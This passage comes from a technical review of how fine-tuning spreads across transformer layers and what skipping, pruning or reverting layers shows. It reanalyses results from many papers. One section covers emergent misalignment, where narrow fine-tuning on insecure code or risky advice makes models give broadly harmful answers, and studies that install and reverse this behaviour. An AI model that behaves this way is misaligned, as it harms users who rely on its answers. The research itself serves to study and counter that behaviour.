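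Zhao and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the next token directly. In the 32B model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They link this late rise to task adaptation emerging. But a base model also has to turn its internal state into a prediction near the end, so the rise may have little to do with fine-tuning. Other properties of the states, such as how many directions they effectively occupy, changed across the layers in nearly the same way in the base and SFT models.

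Zhao and colleagues' most direct test of where ordinary fine-tuning had changed the model was to swap blocks of layers between the two versions. In the 13B model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. On 1,000 questions, 0.003 would be three answers. They acknowledge that the effects are marginal, but they see the same pattern in other models and datasets. A swap can show where a behaviour is computed only if the two models clearly differ in it, and these differences are too small for that.

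The main evidence for the middle layers comes from training only some layers. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments, trained LoRA in some of them, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best placement | Poor placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | – | 13.5% (top fifth) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% (second fifth) | – |
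| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% (middle three fifths) | 22% (bottom fifth) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% (second and third fifths) | 25% (bottom fifth) |

The fifths are numbered from the input, although the paper calls the 7B model's best one "upper-middle". All these scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, the gains in the two larger models are six questions each. The gain in the 7B model is 19 questions, which is harder to explain by chance, but Zhao and colleagues chose the best placement after seeing the results. They also kept the number of trainable weights nearly constant by using a higher LoRA rank when they trained fewer layers, so part of the gain could come from the rank instead of the position. The 7B model's best score is also higher than the 32B model's, so training details probably affected the scores a good deal.

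Zhao and colleagues also trained the 13B model one tenth of its layers at a time, which gave clearer evidence that training the top layers works less well. They tested each version on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Accuracy was 45.0% for the lowest tenth, peaked at 47.7% for the fifth tenth, and fell to 38.2% for the highest. They describe the range from 20% to 80% of the depth as a broad plateau, but within that range the seventh tenth did no better than the lowest and the eighth scored only 42.2%. All ten scores are below the 50% that random guessing would reach if the task was to call each statement toxic or harmless.

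Middle-layer training also changed the 13B model's perplexity least. On prompts from an instruction-following test, perplexity was 14.53 for the base model, 14.54 after middle-layer training, and 14.70 after LoRA in every layer. These differences are small, and a model that has learned less will also stay closer to its base.

The results support a narrower conclusion than Zhao and colleagues draw. Training only the middle layers often works well for these behaviours, while training only the top layers works poorly. The behaviours could still be distributed, because fine-tuning may spread a change over many layers when all of them can be trained and still succeed when only a few can. The top layers nevertheless changed the most in ordinary fine-tuning, so the size of a change is again a poor guide to its importance.

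### How many layers are enough

Xu and colleagues trained LoRA in five layers at a time in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-7B and compared the results with LoRA in every layer. They ranked the layers by an estimate of how much training each one could reduce the loss. The ranking broadly follows depth, with early layers highest. The tasks included two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

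| Accuracy (%) | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen SVAMP | Qwen HellaSwag | LLaMA GSM8K | LLaMA SVAMP | LLaMA HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early five | 75.8 | 53.7 | 79.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 87.6 |
| Middle five | 70.0 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 88.5 |
| Late five | 61.3 | 53.7 | 74.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 85.0 |
| Five spread out | 68.4 | 54.3 | 79.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 88.3 |
| All layers | 70.4 | 59.3 | 89.3 | 20.2 | 39.3 | 92.3 |

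Training five early layers of Qwen gave a higher GSM8K score than training all of its layers, but in LLaMA no choice of five layers reached half the score from training them all. This may be because Qwen could already solve most of these problems, so it had less to learn. LLaMA may have needed changes in more layers, or just more trainable weights. Each layer had the same LoRA settings, so training every layer involved several times as many weights as training five. The best position for the five layers also varied with the model and the task. Spreading them out was never the worst choice, which fits Xu and colleagues' theory that distant layers duplicate less of each other's work.

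Zuo and colleagues trained a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions, varying the number of layers they trained from 4 to 36. They zeroed each layer's attention and MLP outputs in the base model and chose the layers where this changed the predictions most. They compared this method with choosing layers at random, from the bottom up or from the top down.

| Layers trained | Chosen | Random | Lowest | Highest |
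|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 |
| 20 | 9.04 | 9.84 | 9.77 | 10.33 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The figures are perplexities. With 12 layers, the chosen set had a perplexity 25% lower than the random one, a difference of 0.29 in average loss. Training all 36 layers instead of those 12 lowered the loss by another 0.76, so the number of layers mattered more than which ones were chosen. With 28 or 32 layers, training the lowest ones worked better than the selection method. All the strategies give the same result at 36 because they then train the same layers. The perplexity of the chosen sets kept falling until all 36 layers were trained, whereas if only a few layers could learn the task, it should have stopped falling once those layers were included. As in the LLaMA comparison, each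 extra layer also added trainable weights.

Accuracy, however, often stays about the same or improves when only some layers are trained. In a 28-layer model, Zuo and colleagues reached 59.1% on common-sense questions by training 8 chosen layers, compared with 56.9% by training all 28. The advantage disappeared in the largest models. Qwen3-32B reached 87.1% with chosen layers and 87.3% with all of them. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) trained the half of the layers chosen by how much each one changes the model's representations. This lowered the average GLUE score by at most 2.5 points and improved LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on most tasks.

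Test scores and loss on held-out text can disagree about the same model. Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained LoRA in only the half of the layers with the largest gradients. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores on tests of knowledge, maths and programming stayed within 1.5 points of those for LoRA in every layer. But the loss on held-out text was 0.354 instead of 0.309, even after 25% more training steps. One would expect this pattern if many layers normally make small contributions.

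### A broad change from one small update

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one LoRA update in one layer. Soligo and colleagues found that differently fine-tuned models represent the misalignment along similar directions.

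A rank-one update is the product BA of a single column B and a single row A, so it turns any input into B multiplied by a single number. Turner and colleagues put the update in the last matrix of an MLP, whose output goes straight into the residual stream. The update therefore adds one fixed direction to the stream, and the input determines only how much of it is added. The later layers, which still have their original weights, must produce the harmful answers in response to that direction.

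Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a language model judge the answers. Misaligned answers became much more common after this training, then nearly disappeared after further training on 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe examples were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery went away. A single rank-one update can produce the effect, but how easily further training reverses it depends partly on superficial features of the data.

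Whether training a single layer produces a behaviour depends on the layer, but more than one can work. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) separately trained four layers of a 64-layer Qwen model on insecure code. Misalignment was strong after training layer 21 or 41, moderate after layer 31 and essentially absent after layer 51. Training also made the models less coherent, especially at layer 21. A researcher who had trained only layer 21, or only layer 41, might have concluded that misalignment is located there. The result at layer 51 fits the residual-stream explanation, since only 13 layers come after it.

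Pepe and Tipirneni then averaged the changes that each update made to the residual stream and added the result to the original model. This only partly reproduced the misalignment, and did so at strengths that made the model less coherent than the LoRA had. They infer that the behaviour does not reduce to one vector at one layer.

A very small update may also teach a model something different from what ordinary fine-tuning teaches it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, approaching the result of full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. The effect of rank varied with model size. Pepe and Tipirneni generally saw more misalignment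 at rank 32 than at rank 4, so a higher rank does not always make the change narrower.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to the loss to train a narrow version of the change, in which the model misbehaves only on the trained subject. The general version achieved a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance, which they offer as a reason why training tends to find it. A single layer is thus enough here partly because the base model already contains most of what the behaviour needs.

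### Where a change is installed and where it can be reversed

If later layers turn a small change into a behaviour, an experimenter may be able to stop the behaviour in those layers without editing the weights that training changed. In an exploratory experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, the experimenter tried this on a 28-layer Qwen model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. They ran the original model on the same prompts and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads, all in layers 12–19, into the fine-tuned model. A language model rated 27 of the 36 resulting answers as safe, compared with 3 without the copied outputs and 30 for the original model.

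According to the post, fine-tuning had made the change in the MLPs, so the repair was applied to attention heads that training had not altered. The copied outputs came from a model whose residual stream never contained the change, and they could replace the altered signal wherever those heads would have passed it on.

However, the search for the heads began with the 200 parts of the model that the fine-tuning had changed most. If the fine-tuning had changed only the MLPs, every head would have scored zero and should have made that list only through ties, so the fine-tuning may have changed attention too. The repair also raised the model's margin on unrelated science questions, so its effect was not limited to medical advice. Copying 17 random parts hardly raised that margin.

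Zuo and colleagues' attention-only LoRA is firmer evidence for the distinction. Training did not update the MLPs, but most of the LoRA's effect passed through them, so restoring their original outputs could undo much of the change.

An experimenter may be able to reverse a behaviour at a place in the model where the same kind of intervention cannot install it. In the forum experiment, the experimenter also computed a direction from the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' states. Removing this direction from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size lowered it to 12. The experimenter's explanation is that the frozen weights still favour the safe answer, so a repair only has to weaken the signal that overrides it. The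 experimenter did not try copying the fine-tuned heads' outputs into the original model, which would be a closer test.

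## Skipping whole layers without further training

Skipping a layer requires only the model itself, whereas reverting one also requires the base model's weights. Researchers have therefore skipped layers in many models, including some that had not been fine-tuned. Most of these models keep working with a layer missing, and an early explanation for this came from research on image recognition.

### Many paths of different lengths

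In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers that, like transformers, add each block's output to a running total. They argued that such a network is more like a collection of paths of different lengths than a single long chain.

With an input y₀ and two blocks, f₁ and f₂, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

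If the blocks are linear, the last term splits in two and the output becomes a sum of four paths:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)).

Deleting block 1 removes the two paths that pass through it and leaves y₀ + f₂(y₀).

A third block doubles the number of paths to eight. One path goes around every block, three pass through a single block, three pass through two blocks, and one passes through all three. Deleting block 2 removes four of the eight. Two of the three single-block paths survive, but only one of the three two-block paths does, and the three-block path is gone. Deletion therefore removes mostly long paths. In a network of n blocks, which has 2ⁿ paths, the share of paths of length x that survive d deletions is

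C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n.

Veit and colleagues tested this idea on a network with 54 blocks. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image, which had a modest effect. In VGG, an older kind of network in which each layer feeds only the next, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the 54-block network raised its error rate from about 6% to about 20%, and the rise was smooth. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

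However, the number of surviving paths is only a rough guide to performance. In training, nearly all the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, and Veit and colleagues note that many of these survive ten deletions. By their formula, 34% of paths 5 blocks long and 1.5% of paths 17 blocks long survive, yet the network still classified about 80% of images correctly.

The paths are also not independent, because real blocks are not linear. Suppose f₂ squares its input, and y₀ and f₁(y₀) both equal 1. Then f₂ receives their sum, 2, and returns 4. Taken separately, the two paths would give only 1 + 1 = 2, so the other 2 depends on both being present. Even if many paths remain after a block is removed, that doesn't show that the remaining blocks hold a copy of what it did.

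### A language model with one layer missing

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the single-block test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. They skipped each layer in turn and measured the loss on ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely raised the loss.

They also compared each layer's output with the change to the residual stream that would reduce the loss fastest. In every layer, the output pointed slightly towards lower loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities of no more than 0.05, but far stronger than random vectors would produce. This fits the idea that each layer slightly improves the prediction.

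Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, since deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2.

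Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, preparing each token for all the layers above. If so, removing the first layer could eliminate a behaviour that has little to do with that layer in particular.

Swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. After a swap, the later layer runs without the earlier one's output, so any computation that needs the two in sequence would fail. The milder damage suggests that the contributions of many neighbouring layers do not depend much on their order.

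These changes hurt GPT-2's performance less than Pythia's. One possible reason is that GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and may encourage redundancy. Another is that GPT-2's layers are smaller, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. They also acknowledge that averaging over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token. For example, deleting a layer that matters only for arithmetic would barely change the average loss on a collection of web pages and books.

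### Skipping layers in fine-tuned classifiers

Phang, Liu and Bowman had skipped layers in fully fine-tuned models two years before Belrose and colleagues' experiment, in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three relatives of BERT, on twelve tasks. They then compared different layers' representations at the token the classifier reads, using CKA, which scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1.

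In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the layers formed two clusters on nearly every task, with states that were similar within each cluster and dissimilar between them. When ALBERT was fine-tuned on RTE, the clusters were roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. The early states resembled those of the model before fine-tuning, but the late states didn't resemble those of any layer in that model. The late states resembled those of a second copy fine-tuned on the same task, so fine-tuning had moved both copies towards similar representations.

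If the late states are so similar, the last layers may add little. Phang and colleagues tested this by sending the state from an intermediate layer straight to the trained classifier. When RoBERTa classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, discarding the top four layers without retraining lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5.

They also trained new classifiers on the intermediate states of both the fine-tuned and the original models. The classifiers on the original models did far worse at every depth than those on the fine-tuned models. The two versions differ only in the weights of the layers below the cut, so this comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The task depended heavily on what fine-tuning had changed in those layers, even when the layers above the cut were not needed.

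Phang and colleagues then skipped every possible span of layers in fine-tuned RoBERTa on some of the tasks. In many cases, skipping any single layer made little or no difference. The main exception was again the first layer, which mattered a great deal for CoLA (judging grammar), STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) and Cosmos QA (reading comprehension). Skipping several of the upper layers together also often had little effect.

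The number of consecutive middle layers that could be skipped depended on the task. Skipping more than two badly hurt performance on MNLI and RTE, which both require comparing two sentences. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, performance fell sharply only when three or four were skipped. A single word such as "dreadful" can often decide the answer on SST-2, which may be why the model needs fewer layers for that task.

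ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so removing its top layers means applying the same transformation fewer times. It could lose a larger fraction of its layers than RoBERTa could. Fine-tuning changes only this shared set of layer weights, so the layers ALBERT can lose cannot store the new behaviour separately.

Unlike the other two models, ELECTRA showed no clear clusters on most tasks, and discarding almost any number of its top layers made performance extremely poor. Even with a retrained classifier, performance fell quickly after one or two layers were removed. Phang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the original training, in which ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words while the other two learned to fill in hidden ones. The fine-tuning procedure was the same for all three, so whether the top layers can be discarded seems to depend partly on how the base model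 learned to use them.

### Replacing the middle layers with copies of one

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested whether layers that produce similar states all do the same thing, using the 32-layer Llama2-7B without retraining it. The states of its middle layers were highly similar, and skipping larger and larger blocks of those layers lowered test scores gradually. The scores of models with 13 and 70 billion parameters followed nearly the same curve when the same share of their layers was skipped.

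The researchers then kept the number of layers the same but gave every layer in the block the weights of the centre layer. Scores quickly fell to the level of guessing, far below those from skipping the same layers. The replacement would have changed nothing if the middle layers all performed the same function, so they do different things even though their states are similar.

The result shows that the layers are not identical, but two of them could still supply some of the same information. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues show that repeating one layer pushes the residual stream away from the states the later layers can handle. A layer that adds something useful once may do harm by adding it ten times, so the size of the damage is a poor measure of how much the original layers differed. ALBERT works with a repeated layer because it was trained with one from the start.

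Sun and colleagues also ran the middle layers in reverse order and in random orders, and both did less damage than skipping them. The layers must therefore add something useful even when they run out of order, which is evidence against the ideas that they are unused and that each one needs the output of the layer before it. Running all the middle layers on the same input and averaging the results also caused a gradual decline on every test except the GSM8K maths problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

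Adjacent layers may partly compensate for one another. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K score when the method for choosing layers avoided consecutive ones, and 40% when the method allowed them. On a programming test, it kept 60% and 8% of its score, respectively. But skipping six to eight layers at random or at even intervals also lowered accuracy considerably, so spacing alone was not enough to preserve it. Skipping consecutive layers may also do more damage simply because the next layer receives a less familiar state.

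### Choosing an answer and writing one

Claims that language models can do without many of their layers often rest on multiple-choice tests. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites ShortGPT, a method that kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20–30% of its layers. Scores fall much further on tests that require a model to write out a solution. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any retraining, removing layers lowered a Llama model's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9% and a Qwen model's from 89.4% to 2.1%.

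The scoring explains part of this difference. A multiple-choice test usually takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Suppose the right option has a log probability of −2 and the best wrong one −5. If removing a layer changes these to −4 and −4.5, the margin falls from 3 to 0.5, but the answer still counts as correct. Even a model that has lost the ability completely gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

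A model that writes its own solution also has to continue from any mistakes it makes. Suppose that removing a layer raises the chance of a fatal error at each step from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of solving a five-step problem then falls from 99.5% to 95%, while the chance of solving a 500-step problem falls from 61% to less than 1%.

Shrestha and colleagues found that accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of each answer, which no earlier mistake in the answer could have affected. Removing single layers near the middle of the model lowered accuracy substantially, so the model had become worse at arithmetic itself. These were largely the same layers whose removal lowered its GSM8K score.

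Removing layers near the sharpest drops in score often left the text fluent. In Mistral, by contrast, removing layer 24 made the text much more repetitive without lowering the scores, because the model gave a valid answer before rambling. In Qwen, removing layer 23 caused many unmatched brackets in code.

Scores for summarising news articles stayed largely stable in all three models when a single layer was removed, unless removing that layer damaged the model's text in general. Whether a model can still do a task without a layer therefore seems to depend on how many steps the task takes and whether it needs an exact operation, such as multiplication or matching brackets, to which a few layers contribute heavily. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compared removing layers with making every layer narrower in models that also process images. Removing layers did more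 damage for the same reduction in size, especially when the model had to write a free-form answer.

A low score on a written test can overstate how much ability a model has lost. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which removed individual weights instead of layers, describes models that reached the correct answer but kept looping without giving it as a final answer. It counted a response as correct only if the model gave a final answer.

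### Long chains of reasoning

Wang and colleagues removed layers from two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on about 1,000 worked solutions, so its long reasoning comes largely from that fine-tuning.

Removing layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its score on the multiple-choice MMLU test gradually, but its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems was close to zero by the time 10% of the layers were gone. The paper's introduction describes a collapse after the removal of a single layer, but the main experiments show a milder effect. With one layer missing and up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, Qwen3-8B still solved 43–48% of the AIME problems, averaged over three removal methods, and it continued to improve when it had more tokens. That improvement disappeared once two or three layers were missing. In s1.1-7B, removing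 one layer substantially weakened the improvement from extra tokens.

Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues measured the share of answers that contained some 30-token sequence at least ten times. In the intact models, that share was 30% for s1.1-7B and 10% for Qwen3-8B.

| Removal method | s1.1-7B, one layer | s1.1-7B, two layers | Qwen3-8B, one layer | Qwen3-8B, two layers |
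|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that change the stream least (ShortGPT) | 83% | 87% | 40% | 100% |
| Highest layers first | 97% | 63% | 53% | 87% |
| Merging neighbouring layers (LaCo) | 77% | 100% | 3% | 10% |

Loops do not explain all of the damage. Merging layers in Qwen3-8B produced hardly any loops, yet Wang and colleagues report that all three methods impaired the model's long reasoning. With one layer missing, penalising repeated tokens lowered the AIME score from 48% to 12%, though such a penalty also discourages the legitimate repetition that mathematics needs. Letting the model attempt each problem up to 32 times did not recover the lost performance either when two or more layers were missing.

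Wang and colleagues then removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that almost all of them mattered for AIME. They conclude that reasoning relies on contributions from many layers. But every layer runs again for each new token, so a small fault in any layer can ruin a long solution at any of thousands of tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that the layers depend on one another in sequence, as the steps of the reasoning do.

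### The same layers before and after fine-tuning

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) studied shorter problems and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers used four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, and a model trained by reinforcement learning. They zeroed the weights of one layer at a time and tested every version on GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

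The same few layers mattered most in all the versions. In Qwen, these were layer 23 and, to a lesser extent, its neighbours. In Llama, they were mostly layers 15 and 18. Removing one of these critical layers lowered accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer was critical, and the largest drops were 10–30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning is concentrated in specific layers.

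Models missing a critical layer still wrote fluently and often set up a problem correctly. Without layer 23, Qwen's base model calculated that someone reads 0.4 pages a minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. Removing either the attention part or the MLP of layer 23 alone hurt performance. At Llama's layer 18, nearly all of the drop in performance came from removing the MLP.

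Although s1.1-7B belongs to the same family as Nepal's Qwen models, Wang and colleagues found its important layers spread throughout the model. Problem length could explain the difference. If removing a layer makes each step slightly less reliable, the GSM8K score would hardly change, but an AIME solution thousands of tokens long could be ruined. If so, nearly every layer that contributes at all would appear important on long problems, including those whose removal does too little damage at each step to be noticed on short ones.

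Nepal and colleagues also conclude that further training of the base model "does not create new reasoning layers". Their evidence supports this as a claim about which layers the models need. It does not show where fine-tuning made the models better at mathematics, because the researchers zeroed layers instead of reverting them to their state before fine-tuning.

Let D be a fine-tuned model's score, R its score with one layer reverted to its base weights, and S its score with that layer skipped. The loss from skipping is then

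D − S = (D − R) + (R − S).

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 80%. Reverting layer 23 to its base version lowers the score to 79%, and skipping the layer lowers it to 10%. The first drop, of one point, is the loss from undoing the fine-tuned change in that layer. The further 69 points are what the base version of the layer contributes inside the fine-tuned model. Layer 23 therefore looks critical when skipped, even though fine-tuning it added only one point. If the base model already does its arithmetic there, the layer will look critical in every version, wherever fine-tuning made its changes. Zuo and colleagues found something similar: zeroing the same parts with and without LoRA gave similar rankings.

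The two terms can also cancel. Phang and colleagues suggest that the top layers of a fine-tuned model could learn to do almost nothing if an earlier layer has already produced the answer. Skipping such a layer would do no harm, but reverting it might, because its base weights could turn the finished answer back into a state suited to predicting hidden words. In that case, D − R would be positive and R − S negative. This could explain why the top layers of fully fine-tuned RoBERTa seem dispensable even though removing the upper adapters from BERT did the most damage. Phang and colleagues skipped layers instead of reverting them, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

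Experimenters learn more about fine-tuned behaviour when they skip the same layer in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model keeps its whole advantage over the base model, that advantage does not depend on the layer. The comparison fails when both scores drop to near zero, because the advantage then disappears even if fine-tuning never changed the layer. Layer 23 of Qwen is therefore a poor choice for this test on mathematics, and a layer that the base model can do without is a better one.

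*PragWorld* (2025) made a similar comparison with Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, using questions about short conversations and slightly altered versions of them. It zeroed the MLP in one layer at a time. In the original model, this lowered accuracy for layers 2, 9 and 16 but raised it for seven others, which the paper calls harmful layers. Fine-tuning reduced the influence of these harmful layers. When the alteration changed a logical connective, such as "and" or "or", removing early MLPs affected the fine-tuned model less than the original, while removing MLPs in the final layers lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Fine-tuning can therefore change how important a layer is, although the layers critical for mathematics stayed the same in Qwen and Llama.

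## Training a model to work with fewer layers

When removing layers makes a model fail, further training often restores much of what it lost. This recovery does not show that the deleted layers were redundant, because the remaining layers may have learned to replace them during that training. A layer is redundant if the rest of the model can already perform its function without further training. In the toy model of small shares, a layer left on its own cannot produce the behaviour, but training can strengthen it until it does.

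The remaining layers may instead contain everything the behaviour needs, but work badly because the first layer above the gap receives unfamiliar input. A small correction at the gap would then restore the behaviour. Recovery training can correct this mismatch and teach a lost function at the same time, so we can't tell from a higher score afterwards which of the two caused it.

### Deleting the layers that change the stream least

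Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested how many layers seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters could lose before they stopped answering questions correctly. Their method relies on the residual stream. If a span of layers hardly changes the stream, the next layer receives nearly the same input whether or not the span is there.

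For a span of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they compared the state entering the span with the state leaving it, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) arccos[ x_ℓ · x_ℓ₊ₙ / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_ℓ₊ₙ‖) ].

The expression in square brackets is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so d is the angle between them as a fraction of 180 degrees. d is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. A change in the vector's length does not affect d.

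The researchers chose a value of n, averaged d over many texts for every possible starting layer, and deleted the span with the smallest average. They then gave the shortened model 5,000 steps of recovery training, which they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits, and applied the LoRA updates only to the feed-forward parts.

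In most of the models, the spans with the smallest distances were in the deeper layers. Spans that included the last layer usually had some of the largest distances, so the method tends to delete deeper layers but keep the last one.

### A sudden collapse and a gradual rise in loss

As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test stayed nearly level and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

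| Models | Layers in the intact model | Share deleted at the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | 32 and 40 | 20% |

Recovery training raised MMLU scores only modestly and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before the scores collapsed. Scores stayed level over most of the same range without it, so the remaining layers were largely sufficient for this test without further training. Recovery training made more difference on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

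Before recovery training, loss on web text rose steeply to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. After recovery training, the loss rose slowly and roughly in a straight line as layers were removed, with no jump at that point. In Llama-2-70B, it kept rising slowly until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A shortened model could therefore predict web text fairly well and still do no better than guessing on MMLU.

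Gromov and colleagues do not settle the reason. One possibility is that predicting most words in web text depends on grammar and common phrases, which a model can relearn from a few hundred million tokens. The same training would teach it little of the specialised knowledge that MMLU tests.

The researchers conclude that recovery training repairs the damage at the cut rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Their main evidence comes from a simpler method that always deletes the layers just below the last one. This soon reduced Llama-2-70B's MMLU scores to nearly the level of guessing, but after recovery training they nearly matched those of the angular-distance method. Recovery training used general web text, which is unlikely to have taught the model so many exam answers, so the knowledge was probably still in the remaining layers.

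The effect of LoRA rank also suggests that recovery training mainly repairs a mismatch, at least for MMLU. In Llama-2-7B, rank-2 updates gave the best MMLU scores. In Mistral, lower ranks improved MMLU but worsened the loss on web text, so the loss may also benefit from relearning.

On two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag, Llama-2-70B's scores began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

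### What the collapse point can and cannot show

When a model collapses after losing 45% of its layers, the steady rise in loss suggests that the deleted layers contributed something. Each deletion may have narrowed the right option's lead without changing the multiple-choice score. The layer whose deletion triggers the collapse may matter only because so many others are already gone, so the collapse doesn't show that this layer held the knowledge.

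Accuracy drops suddenly because most MMLU questions fail together. This suggests that the model has lost something they all need, such as usable input to the layers above the gap or the ability to match an answer to its letter. If each fact depended on a few layers of its own, questions across MMLU's 57 subjects would fail at different points and accuracy would decline gradually.

The collapse point also depends on which layers are deleted. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four models into pairs of neighbouring layers and deleted every combination of up to six pairs (four in the largest model). They scored each of the roughly 53,000 shortened models with and without a repair. Without repair, when four or more pairs were deleted, removing the best single span gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best combination of separate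 spans. Gromov's method always deletes a single span, so the models it was tested on might have kept working after more deletions if these had been spread across their depth.

Spreading the deletions helps because neighbouring layers interact. Su and colleagues found that, outside a few critical layers (usually the first ones), deleting two nearby pairs raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess shrank as the distance between the pairs grew, and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. It remained when they replaced each deleted layer's output with its average, so they attribute it to lost computation.

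A positive interaction like this could mean that neighbouring layers partly back each other up, but it would also appear if the layers made small contributions in the same direction. Su and colleagues also show that the change in a model's predictions grows roughly with the square of the error in the residual stream, as long as the error is small. If two layers shift the stream by the same amount in the same direction, deleting both causes twice the error of deleting one, and so about four times the damage. That is twice the sum of the separate damages, even though neither layer can replace the other.

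### Repairing the gap with the weights frozen

To find out how much of the damage is mismatch, an experimenter can allow only very simple corrections. Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Hopscotch*, skipped attention parts while keeping every feed-forward part and all the original weights. They trained only four numbers per layer, which scale the two outputs and the two copies of the stream to which the layer adds them:

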